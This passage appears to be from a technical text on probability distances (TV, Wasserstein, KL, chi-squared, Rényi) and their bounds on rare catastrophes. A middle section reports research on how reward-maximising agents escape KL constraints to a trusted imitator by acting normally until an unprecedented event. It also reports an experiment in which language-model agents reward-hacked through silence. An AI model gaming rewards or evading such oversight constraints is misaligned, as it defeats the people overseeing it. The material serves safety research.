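With K = 1, the pump's W1 becomes 1.0004. The same method works for several levels of harm if we add the difference in harm to the difference in appearance. But we must then decide which displays are fatal before we can compute the distance, and small errors that cross the boundary between harm levels are no longer counted as small. If a vehicle touches a pedestrian when the prediction was 1 mm of clearance, the prediction is now off by K plus a millimetre.

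Even without a jump, combining several variables requires a judgement about their relative weights. If outcomes include a reactor's temperature and pressure, whoever chooses the ground metric has to decide how many degrees count as much as one bar. Different weights can reverse the ranking of two models.

TV is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which all distinct outcomes are one unit apart. The average distance under a coupling is then the probability that the paired draws differ, and the minimum of this probability over all couplings is TV. A slope of at most 1 means only that no two values of the function differ by more than 1, so the test functions are the same as TV's, up to an added constant. Using TV therefore requires no judgement about which outcomes are alike.

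Another option is a bisimulation pseudometric, used by Delgrange and colleagues, which compares states by their future behaviour under a given policy. In the version based on labels, two states with different labels, such as "failure" and "safe", are at distance 1. For states with the same label, the distance is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions over next states, multiplied by a discount factor. The definition is recursive but has a unique solution.

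Suppose two states look identical, but one leads to failure in exactly three steps and the other never does. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are 0.9³ = 0.729 apart. The metric thus separates them long before any camera could. Delgrange and colleagues call this distance intractable to compute in practice, especially for continuous states, and instead bound it through measurable errors of the learned model. The labels still have to come from someone who knows what failure is. (A distance can also depend directly on the decision at stake, as in Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, which belongs with the later discussion of decisions.)

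### Other classes of test functions

Adding functions to the class F can increase an integral probability metric but never decrease it. A smaller class therefore sets a standard that is easier to meet but guarantees less.

**Weighted total variation.** *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024), a paper on sequential decisions, lists a version of TV that allows losses with no maximum. Each outcome x has a weight w(x), and a test function's values at any two outcomes can differ by at most the sum of those outcomes' weights. The distance is the sum of w(x) × |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes. In the earlier damage example, suppose a catastrophe has a weight of 10,000 and every other outcome has a weight of 1. Model A, which was wrong about minor damage, then scores 0.02, and model B, which ruled out the catastrophe, scores 10.001. Plain TV ranked them in the opposite order.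 The guarantee covers only losses that meet the same limit as the test functions, so an outcome with too low a weight can still cause a large error.

**Threshold events.** The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between the probabilities under P and Q of any event of the form "the clearance is at most t". For the vehicle at the barrier, the gaps are 0.01 at contact and 0.10 at 1 m, so the distance is 0.10. If a catastrophe is one quantity crossing a limit, the Kolmogorov distance bounds |p − q| with no margin and no dependence on units. If it is a quantity falling between two limits, such as a temperature in a dangerous band, |p − q| is at most twice the distance.

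The Kolmogorov distance gives no useful bound on the error in the predicted probability of an event whose outcomes are scattered along the scale. Suppose a machine vibrates at an odd number of hertz from 1 to 199, each equally likely, and the model predicts an even number from 2 to 200, each equally likely. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.01. If only the odd frequencies break the machine, the true probability of breakage, p, is 1 and the predicted probability, q, is 0. The distance also ignores how far past the limit an outcome goes, so it can't bound the average loss when the loss has no maximum.

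A small W1 implies a small Kolmogorov distance if one of the distributions is spread out. Suppose Q has a probability density of at most C per metre of clearance. A ramp of width r then adds at most Cr/2 to the predicted probability of a threshold event, so the total error is at most Cr/2 + W1/r. The r that minimizes this bound gives √(2C × W1), which is about 0.014 when C is 0.1 per metre and W1 is 1 mm. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) studies bounds of this kind. The square root makes them weak for rare events, because reducing the bound by a factor of 100 requires W1 to be 10,000 times smaller.

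**Bounded smooth functions.** The Dudley metric, also called the bounded Wasserstein distance, uses test functions that stay between −1 and 1 and have slope at most 1. It bounds the error for losses limited in both size and slope. For margins r up to one unit of distance, it also gives the same safety-margin inequality as W1, because the ramp multiplied by r belongs to the class. It stays finite even when outcomes are so extreme that W1 is infinite, but it barely reflects severity. In Dudley's example, it goes to zero, as TV does, while the error in the average loss stays at 1.

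**Kernels.** Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k(x, y), a score for how similar two outcomes are. A common choice is 1 for identical outcomes, falling towards 0 with distance. Its square is

MMD² = E[ k(X, X′) ] + E[ k(Y, Y′) ] − 2 E[ k(X, Y) ]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. It is zero if real outcomes resemble predicted ones as much as each group resembles itself. As an integral probability metric, it uses functions built from the kernel whose norm, a measure of their size and roughness, is at most 1. If a loss has norm M, its average is off by at most M × MMD.

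The guarantee depends on M, which can be enormous for a loss that changes abruptly. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the catastrophe's test function has no finite norm. The kernel's width matters as much for MMD as the ground metric does for W1. If similarity fades within a tenth of a millimetre, the robot arm's 1 mm error scores √2, almost the same as a 1 m error. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) warns that narrow kernels may saturate much as TV does. A wide kernel avoids this, but a rare catastrophe still barely changes the result. If P is Q with one-thousandth of each outcome's probability moved to a catastrophe, MMD is at most 0.0015 for a kernel between 0 and 1, however distant or terrible the catastrophe is.

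The most direct approach is to list the hazards that matter, as events A₁ to A_m, and use the largest gap |P(A_i) − Q(A_i)| as the distance. If this distance is at most e, every listed hazard has true probability at most its predicted probability plus e. The bound requires no margin or ground metric, and it holds even if the model is wrong about everything else.

The hazard-list distance misses hazards that nobody thought of and combinations of listed ones. Suppose fire and sprinkler failure each have probability 0.01 in both the model and reality. The model treats them as independent, so it gives the combination a probability of 0.0001. In reality the same power fault causes both, so the combination has probability 0.01. The hazard-list distance is zero, although the model underestimates the probability of an uncontrolled fire by a factor of 100. Listing the combination as its own hazard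 would fix this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards.

Even for a listed hazard, the bound is additive, like the TV bound, so it is weak when the nominal probability is tiny. Detecting a large relative error in a tiny probability requires a distance based on the ratio of P to Q.

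## KL divergence and average log loss

The best-known measure built on the ratio of P to Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes that really occur:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Most probabilistic predictors, including language models, learn by reducing KL, though their developers usually speak of reducing log loss. If a model gave probability Q(x) to the outcome that occurred, its log loss is −log Q(x). Averaging this under P, and adding and subtracting log P(x), gives

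average log loss of Q = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

Here H(P) is the entropy of P, which is the average log loss of a perfect model, so KL is the model's excess log loss. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so cutting the average log loss by 0.1 nats cuts KL by exactly 0.1 nats. We can measure only the sum of the two terms on a test set, which makes it hard to establish that KL is small, as a later section explains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that supervised training minimises the KL from the training set's own distribution to the model, and the training set is only a sample from P.

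### Which distribution comes first

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a pump either fails or works (the numbers are invented):

| True probability of failure | Model's probability | KL with P first | KL with Q first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.10 | 0 | infinite | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 | infinite |

KL(P||Q) is twice as large when the model underestimates the probability of failure as when it overestimates it by the same amount. If the model gives the failure zero probability and it happens, the log loss on that outcome is infinite, and so is the average. Raising that probability to one in a billion brings KL(P||Q) down to 1.75 nats.

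For a world model, KL(P||Q) is the safer direction, because a finite value means that the model's distribution Q rules out nothing that can happen under the true distribution P. KL(Q||P) can be small even when the model gives a real danger zero probability. But Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a finite KL(P||Q) can be hard to guarantee. The chance that a trained predictor has a large KL can fall exponentially with the amount of data while its expected KL stays infinite. This is because a sample of any size may omit a possible event, and the predictor may then give that event zero probability.

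### From KL to total variation

Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on KL into a bound on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P||Q) / 2 )

The proof reduces the problem to two outcomes, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) also does for the next bound. Merging all outcomes into the event whose predicted and true probabilities differ most and its complement preserves TV and can only lower KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two probabilities p and q. As q moves away from a fixed p, KL grows at the rate |q − p| / (q(1 − q)), which is at least 4|q − p| because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. Integrating this rate from p to q gives KL ≥ 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality rearranged.

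For the pump in the first row of the table, KL is 0.144, so TV is at most 0.27, though it is actually 0.09. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small TV requires a much smaller KL. For example, a TV of 0.001 requires a KL of 0.000002. Pinsker is particularly loose for rare events, because q(1 − q) is then far below 1/4. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a refined version for small probabilities. In its two-sided form, |p − q| is at most √(2 × KL × the larger of p and q).

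Once KL reaches 2 nats, Pinsker only guarantees that TV is at most 1, which is always true. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still gives some information:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(P||Q)) )

When KL is 3 nats, for example, Bretagnolle-Huber shows that TV is at most 0.975. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker gives the tighter bound up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle-Huber above that. Since either inequality converts a bound on KL into a bound on TV, TV's guarantees for bounded losses also apply when KL is bounded.

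### Losses without a maximum

Unlike TV, KL can also limit the error for a loss with no maximum, provided that extreme losses are rare enough under Q. For any λ above zero,

E_P[loss] ≤ ( KL(P||Q) + log E_Q[ e^(λ·loss) ] ) / λ

This is the variational or Donsker-Varadhan bound. To prove it, multiply each Q(x) by e^(λ·loss(x)) and divide by Z = E_Q[e^(λ·loss)], so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. Call the result R. Writing out the definition of KL gives

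KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) − λ E_P[loss] + log Z

The left side can't be negative, so rearranging gives the bound. The bound is exact when P equals R, so R is the worst true distribution at its distance from Q.

Suppose a model predicts that flood damage follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 million euros. If KL(P||Q) is at most 0.1 nats, the best choice of λ gives an upper bound of about 1.52 million euros on the true average. The worst case is an exponential distribution with that average. If the predicted distribution is instead normal with standard deviation σ, the true average can exceed the predicted one by at most σ√(2 KL), which is 0.45σ at 0.1 nats.

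The bound holds only if E_Q[e^(λ·loss)] is finite for some λ > 0. If the probability of large losses under Q falls more slowly than any exponential, no such λ exists. Then, for any KL radius around Q, however small, some P within it has an average loss as large as you like. A later section covers the consequences for rewards with heavy-tailed errors.

The distribution R also appears in the fine-tuning of language models. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty of β times KL(tuned model||original model). Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal tuned model multiplies each original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. This is R with the reward in place of the loss and 1/β in place of λ. Optimising under a KL penalty therefore shifts probability in the same way as the worst case of the bound, towards extreme outcomes where the gain per unit of KL is largest.

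### Errors over a sequence

A model that predicts a sequence gives probabilities for each next outcome in light of the history so far. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. This gives the chain rule:

KL(P||Q) over n steps = Σ over steps t of E_P[ KL( P(next | history) || Q(next | history) ) ]

When uses of a model are independent, the KL of the whole record is the number of uses times the KL of one use. The nearly fair coin from earlier has a KL of 0.00000002 nats per toss, or 0.0002 nats over 10,000 tosses, and Pinsker's inequality then gives the same TV limit as before, 0.01. The catastrophe example has the same TV per use, but its KL is infinite from the first use because the model gave the catastrophe zero probability.

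The average in the chain rule runs over histories that P generates, and using other histories can give a misleading answer. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies a student policy that learns from a teacher by reducing KL(student||teacher), so the relevant histories are the student's own. In one of the paper's constructions, a nearly perfect student makes a large error only in a situation it almost never reaches, while a much worse student reaches that situation often. If training scores both on the worse student's histories, the worse student can score better, and common training methods then keep it. The paper's remedy gives less weight to histories that the policy under evaluation would rarely produce.

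### The total error of a Bayesian predictor

The chain rule leads to an unusually strong guarantee. Suppose a predictor starts with a list of candidate models, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Its probability for any sequence is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. If the true distribution P is on the list with weight w, then for every sequence x

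Q(x) ≥ w · P(x)

because the other candidates can only add to the average. So the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is at most log(1/w) for every sequence, and KL(P||Q), being an average of such logarithms, is also at most log(1/w). By the chain rule, this KL is the sum of the expected errors at each step. The total expected KL over all time is therefore at most log(1/w). Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives this derivation as a simplified form of older proofs.

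With a million equally weighted candidates, the total expected KL is at most 13.8 nats, however long the predictor runs, so at most 138 steps can have an expected KL above 0.1. But, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* notes, bounds of this kind don't show when the large errors occur. Suppose all million candidates agree about a dam until the day it fails, and only the true candidate predicts the failure. The Bayesian predictor makes no error before or after that day, but it gives the failure, the one event that mattered, a probability of one in a million, which accounts for the full 13.8 nats.

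The guarantee also requires the truth to be on the list. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that if it isn't, the predictor's total KL is still at most that of any candidate plus the logarithm of one over that candidate's weight. But even the best candidate's total may then grow forever.

Real training only approximates the ideal Bayesian predictor, and Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee survives. Suppose the KL from the ideal predictor to the trained one is at most η. Averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, the trained predictor's extra KL is also at most η. In a single environment of weight w, however, the total can be of the order of

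log(1/w) + η/w

If w is one in a million and η is 0.01 nats, the first term is still 13.8 but the second is 10,000. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Their construction makes the predictions bad after an opening sequence that is rare overall but certain in one environment, so the average log loss barely rises. Giving an important kind of environment a fraction λ of the training data changes its second term to η/λ, which is a good argument for oversampling rare, dangerous environments.

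The KL divergence is then at most 13.8 nats from the truth to the ideal predictor and 0.01 from the ideal predictor to the trained one, but it can be in the thousands from the truth to the trained predictor. This is possible because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, which would limit the third divergence to the sum of the first two.

### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this can affect safety. They consider an agent that maximises an imperfect reward, so very high reward may come from harmful behaviour. A common precaution is to keep the agent close in KL to a policy that people trust. Developers usually don't have a formula for the trusted policy, so they train a model to imitate it and keep the agent close to that model instead.

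Developers want KL(agent||trusted) to be small, because this heavily penalises any action that the trusted policy would almost never take. They constrain KL(agent||imitator), and training the imitator makes KL(trusted||imitator) small. Cohen and colleagues need only two lines to show that these two don't limit the first:

- The trusted policy never takes some action.
- The imitator and the agent both take it with probability 0.005.

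KL(agent||imitator) is then 0 and KL(trusted||imitator) is 0.005, but KL(agent||trusted) is infinite.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations are enough to compute KL(expert||policy) but not KL(policy||expert), which requires the expert's own probabilities. Log loss on human demonstrations barely changes when a model gives a little probability to things the humans would never do. If the trusted policy is a model, its probabilities are available, and Liu and colleagues prove that a student can then learn with KL(student||teacher) as its objective. Some of their guarantees assume that no student gives any sequence of actions more than a fixed multiple of the teacher's probability, which rules out the two-line example.

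### A theorem about unprecedented events

The two-line example shows that the constraint can fail, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does fail for Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian predictor that takes every computer program as a candidate and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. Nobody can compute it exactly, but it serves as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

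Let E be an event that has never happened before, and suppose it now happens. The theorem states that some policy achieves nearly the highest utility available to the agent while its KL from the imitator, in bits, stays below

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the utility function, and d is a small constant. The third term concerns the product of the target utility v and ξ, the imitator's probability for the history so far. Neither the number of training examples nor the length of the agent's future appears.

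The proof takes any program that imitates the demonstrator and adds an instruction to switch to a nearly optimal policy once E has happened. If the addition takes 100 bits, the new program starts with 2^(−100) times the weight of the old one. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights. The same instruction can be added to every program on the list, so when E happens, the imitator still gives the nearly optimal policy at least 2^(−100) of its total weight. An agent that adopts this policy is therefore at most 100 bits from the imitator in KL.

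This is the inequality Q ≥ w · P again. It guarantees that a Bayesian predictor is never far from the truth, but it also holds for every other candidate that fits the data, including one that becomes harmful later.

By the chain rule, an agent adds nothing to its KL divergence while it imitates the base model, so it can imitate until something unprecedented happens and use its whole KL budget then. More training data makes the simplest remaining unprecedented event more complex, meaning it takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They conclude that only a fairly tight limit on KL over the agent's whole lifetime would prevent it from getting nearly maximal reward.

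In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that an agent able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards generalise further, since people might well reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken themselves. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it measures utility by the agent's own world model, which may be just as wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

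### The experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (pieces of text), and the agent's design capped its total KL from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per episode. The researchers ran four experiments at 10 nats and three at 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently trained.

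The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few responses. Once the transcript consisted of silence, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. When allowed 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

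GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Doubling the episode length with the same total KL budget halved the KL per token, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

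The agent may have been further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. If an agent always does something, its KL from another policy is at least log(1/p), where p is that policy's probability of doing it. With a KL of 10 nats, an agent can therefore always do something that the other policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about the training data, not a measurement. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of the theory, that nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small, one-off increase in KL.

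### Total variation and a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation (TV) would work worse than KL divergence, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A TV limit of 0.01 lets the agent move 0.01 of probability from its least rewarding behaviour to any other. A reward maximiser moves it to the most rewarding behaviour available, even if the trusted policy never behaves that way. They prove that under a TV constraint, only optimal actions become more likely, and these are the most worrying actions if the reward is wrong. If the KL divergence from the trusted policy is finite, the agent can't do anything that the trusted policy never does. KL keeps this advantage only if the base policy gives such actions a probability of zero, and a Bayesian imitator almost never does.

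Another option is to keep KL and change the imitator. A pessimistic imitator keeps only the candidate models whose posterior weights are above a cutoff, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three of the remaining models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

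With a low enough cutoff, the true demonstrator very probably stays among the candidates. The imitator's probability for any action is then never above the demonstrator's. Lowering the second distribution's probabilities can only raise KL, so

KL(agent||trusted) ≤ KL(agent||pessimistic imitator)

for every agent. This is the bound that the ordinary imitator couldn't provide. In their words, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

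The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and some useful but unfamiliar actions may be unavailable. Requests for help become rarer, since the sum over all time of the cube of their probability is finite. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of candidates, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

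*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a follow-up, drops the KL constraint. Its agent, also uncomputable, has a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that terrible rewards will follow, so its predicted value falls below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over. The open-mindedness that weakened the KL constraint now triggers caution. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent's optimising part never causes the event E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and a larger L also makes the agent more timid about harmless novelties.

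These results concern an agent that optimises against an imitator. Imitation alone may be much less dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

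## How far each distance lets a rare catastrophe be underestimated

Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, and an overseer has established that the true distribution P is within 0.01 of the predicted distribution Q. If the distance is total variation (TV), the true probability p of the catastrophe could be one in a hundred. If the distance limits the ratio of P to Q at every outcome, p is at most 1.01 in a billion. KL divergence and related measures give limits between these two.

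### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, we can merge all outcomes into two, the catastrophe and everything else. Merging can't increase an f-divergence, so if P is within the radius, the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) is within it too.

Every p that passes this two-outcome test is also possible for the full distribution. To construct an example, multiply Q's probabilities by p/q inside the catastrophe and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) outside it. The ratio of P to Q then takes only two values, and merging loses nothing. The largest true probability is therefore the largest p for which

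q · φ( p/q ) + (1 − q) · φ( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ radius

where φ is the convex function that defines the divergence.

For TV, p is q + 0.01. For KL(P||Q), p solves p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.01. When p and q are small, the second term is close to q − p, which leaves roughly p × (log(p/q) − 1) = 0.01. The solution is p ≈ 0.00079, or about one in 1,300.

KL in the other order, KL(Q||P), hardly improves on TV. The catastrophe contributes q log(q/p), which is negligible because q is one in a billion. The rest of the divergence is about −log(1 − p), so a limit of 0.01 still allows p to be as high as 0.00995.

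For the Wasserstein distance W1, which isn't an f-divergence, the bound comes from the safety-margin inequality. If every other outcome is at least a distance d from the catastrophe, p is at most q + 0.01/d. A catastrophe 100 units from every other outcome could have a true probability of one in 10,000.

### Divergences that penalise large ratios

**Chi-squared** averages the ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

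χ²(P||Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) = E_P[ P(x)/Q(x) ] − 1

If an outcome is 1,000 times as likely as the model predicts, chi-squared averages in the ratio itself, 1,000, while KL averages in its natural logarithm, 6.9. With two outcomes, chi-squared is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the true probability of the catastrophe and q is the predicted one. If chi-squared is at most 0.01 and q is small, p can exceed q by at most about √(0.01 × q), which is 3.2 in a million when q is one in a billion.

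**Rényi divergence** has an adjustable order α, here above 1, which sets how heavily large ratios count:

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ]

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Mironov (2017) proves in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that it never decreases as α rises, so the same radius is a stronger claim at a high order than at a low one.

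**Max-divergence** is the limit as α goes to infinity, where only the largest ratio counts:

D_max(P||Q) = log of the largest value of P(x)/Q(x)

If it is at most r, no event's true probability is more than e^r times the model's.

Definitions of Rényi divergence differ, as they do for TV. Some papers divide by α(α − 1) where Mironov divides by α − 1, so a value of 0.1 at order 10 in their convention equals 1 in his.

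For each distance, the table gives the largest true probability p possible at a radius of 0.01. It also gives the radius an overseer would need to certify that p is at most one in 100 million, which is ten times the model's figure.

| Distance | Largest p at radius 0.01 | Radius needed for p ≤ 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| W1, catastrophe at distance d | 0.01/d | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ × d |
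| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00995 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| KL(P‖Q) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chi-squared | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.27 |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 |

The radii in the last column measure different things, so the contrast between an ordinary number like 2.3 and a hopelessly small one like 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ is a weaker argument for max-divergence than it looks. A max-divergence of 2.3 (the logarithm of 10) means that no outcome, including those nobody has ever seen, is more than ten times as likely as the model predicts. A later section covers how far data can establish this.

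Less extreme limits are easier to meet. With the same nominal probability, RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 requires a radius of 0.000025 in TV and 0.00023 in KL(P||Q), but about 0.6 in chi-squared. A chi-squared radius of 0.6 still strongly constrains the probabilities the model gives to rare outcomes, but it allows fairly large errors about common ones.

### Why only a bound on the ratio covers every rarity

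A planner might hope to compensate for a weak distance by choosing plans with an even lower nominal probability. Suppose q falls by another factor of a billion, to 10⁻¹⁸, and the radius stays at 0.01. The largest true probability is then:

- 0.01 under TV, as before
- 0.00031 under KL(P||Q), down from 0.00079
- one in 10 billion under chi-squared, about 32,000 times lower than before
- 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁸ under max-divergence, which falls by the full factor of a billion.

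So under KL, a planner gains almost nothing by searching for plans that the model rates as extraordinarily safe.

Chi-squared does better, but its protection also weakens as events become rarer. If an event is 1,000 times as likely as the model's estimate q, that adds about a million times q to chi-squared. A radius of 0.01 therefore rules out a thousandfold underestimate when q is one in a million, but allows one when q is below one in 100 million. For any f-divergence with a finite φ, and any fixed factor c, the left side of the two-outcome formula goes to zero as q does, so the model can underestimate sufficiently rare events by that factor. This is also true of Rényi divergence at every finite order, although the events may have to be extremely rare. At order 10 and radius 0.01, a thousandfold underestimate is possible only when q is below about 10⁻³¹.

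Max-divergence limits how far a model can underestimate a rare catastrophe because it caps the ratio of true to predicted probability for every outcome. No weaker condition guarantees such a limit for every event. If every event's true probability is at most c times the model's, the same holds for events made up of a single outcome, so the ratio is at most c for every outcome.

### The Rényi bound

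The two-outcome equation has no simple solution at most Rényi orders, but Hölder's inequality gives a formula that holds for every event A. Write each true probability as a product:

P(A) = Σ over x in A of [ P(x) / Q(x)^((α−1)/α) ] × Q(x)^((α−1)/α)

Hölder's inequality limits a sum of products by the product of two separate sums, each raised to a power. Here it gives

P(A) ≤ ( Σ over A of P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α) )^(1/α) × Q(A)^((α−1)/α)

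Extending the remaining sum from A to all outcomes can only increase it, and the full sum is e^((α−1)·D_α) by the definition of Rényi divergence. So

P(A) ≤ ( e^(D_α(P||Q)) × Q(A) )^((α−1)/α)

At order 10 and radius 0.01, the formula gives 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the running case, while the exact answer is 6.3 × 10⁻⁹. At order 2 it gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the exact answer for that order. Mironov notes that the formula is loose when the divergence is near zero. Even if P and Q were identical, it would give q raised to a power below 1, which is larger than q.

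He also shows how the guarantee depends on the baseline probability. With a divergence of 0.1 at order 10, an event with probability 0.5 under one distribution has a probability of at most 0.586 under the other. For a baseline of 0.001 the limit is 0.00218, and for one in a million it is 4.36 in a million. The limit is therefore about 1.2 times the baseline in the first case, 2.2 times in the second and 4.4 times in the third. For a baseline of one in a billion, it would be 8.7 times.

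### Right within a factor, with exceptions

Mironov's subject is differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. P and Q are then the distributions of the published result with and without one person's record. The strict standard limits the max-divergence between them. Many useful methods can't meet it, so a common relaxation allows an extra term:

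P(A) ≤ e^a × Q(A) + b for every event A

For a world model, this means its predictions are right within a factor of e^a, except for a small amount b of probability. For a given a, the smallest possible b is the sum of P(x) − e^a·Q(x) over the outcomes where this is positive. The mixed form ranges from the total variation distance, which is the smallest b when a is zero, to a max-divergence bound, where b is zero.

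This is a natural way to describe a model that is accurate in general but misses a few outcomes. For safety, the exception b matters more than the factor a. Suppose a model is right within a factor of 2, except on outcomes with a total probability of one in a million. The bound for the running case is then 2 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶, and almost all of it comes from b. Mironov raises the same problem in privacy, where b can represent either slightly weaker protection or the complete exposure of a person's secret.

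A Rényi radius r at order α implies the mixed form for any b between 0 and 1, with

a = r + log(1/b) / (α − 1)

The proof has two cases. If e^r·Q(A) is at most b^(α/(α−1)), the Hölder bound makes P(A) at most b. Otherwise, the same bound rearranges to P(A) ≤ e^a·Q(A). With order 10, a radius of 0.01 and b at one in a billion, e^a is 10.1, so p is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of this conversion and of tighter ones. One tighter conversion reduces the factor from 10.1 to 7.0 and the bound to 8.0 × 10⁻⁹. If q is already known, it is better to use the Rényi divergence directly, because converting to the mixed form requires choosing b and usually loses some precision.

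### Controlling every order at once

There is another reason to prefer Rényi divergence for rare events. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, point out that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for such events. Controlling relative error requires a bound on log p in terms of log q, but the variational bound for KL limits p itself. They derive a Rényi version that bounds log p from above and below.

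In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2019), Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues choose the best order of Rényi divergence for each level of rarity. An invented example shows how much this can help. A model predicts that the water level behind a dam follows a normal distribution, but the real levels follow the same distribution shifted upwards by 0.14 standard deviations. The dam overflows when the level reaches six standard deviations above the predicted average, which has a probability of about one in a billion under the model.

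An overseer who knew only that KL(P||Q) is 0.01 nats would have to allow for a true probability as high as 0.00079. But for two normal distributions with the same spread, the Rényi divergence at order α is α times the KL, or 0.01α here. With these values, the Hölder bound is tightest at an order of about 46, where it limits the true probability to 2.4 in a billion, close to the actual 2.3 in a billion. The max-divergence is infinite in this example, because the ratio of the two densities keeps growing as the water rises. So knowing the Rényi divergence at high orders can give a good guarantee about a particular catastrophe even when the density ratio has no bound.

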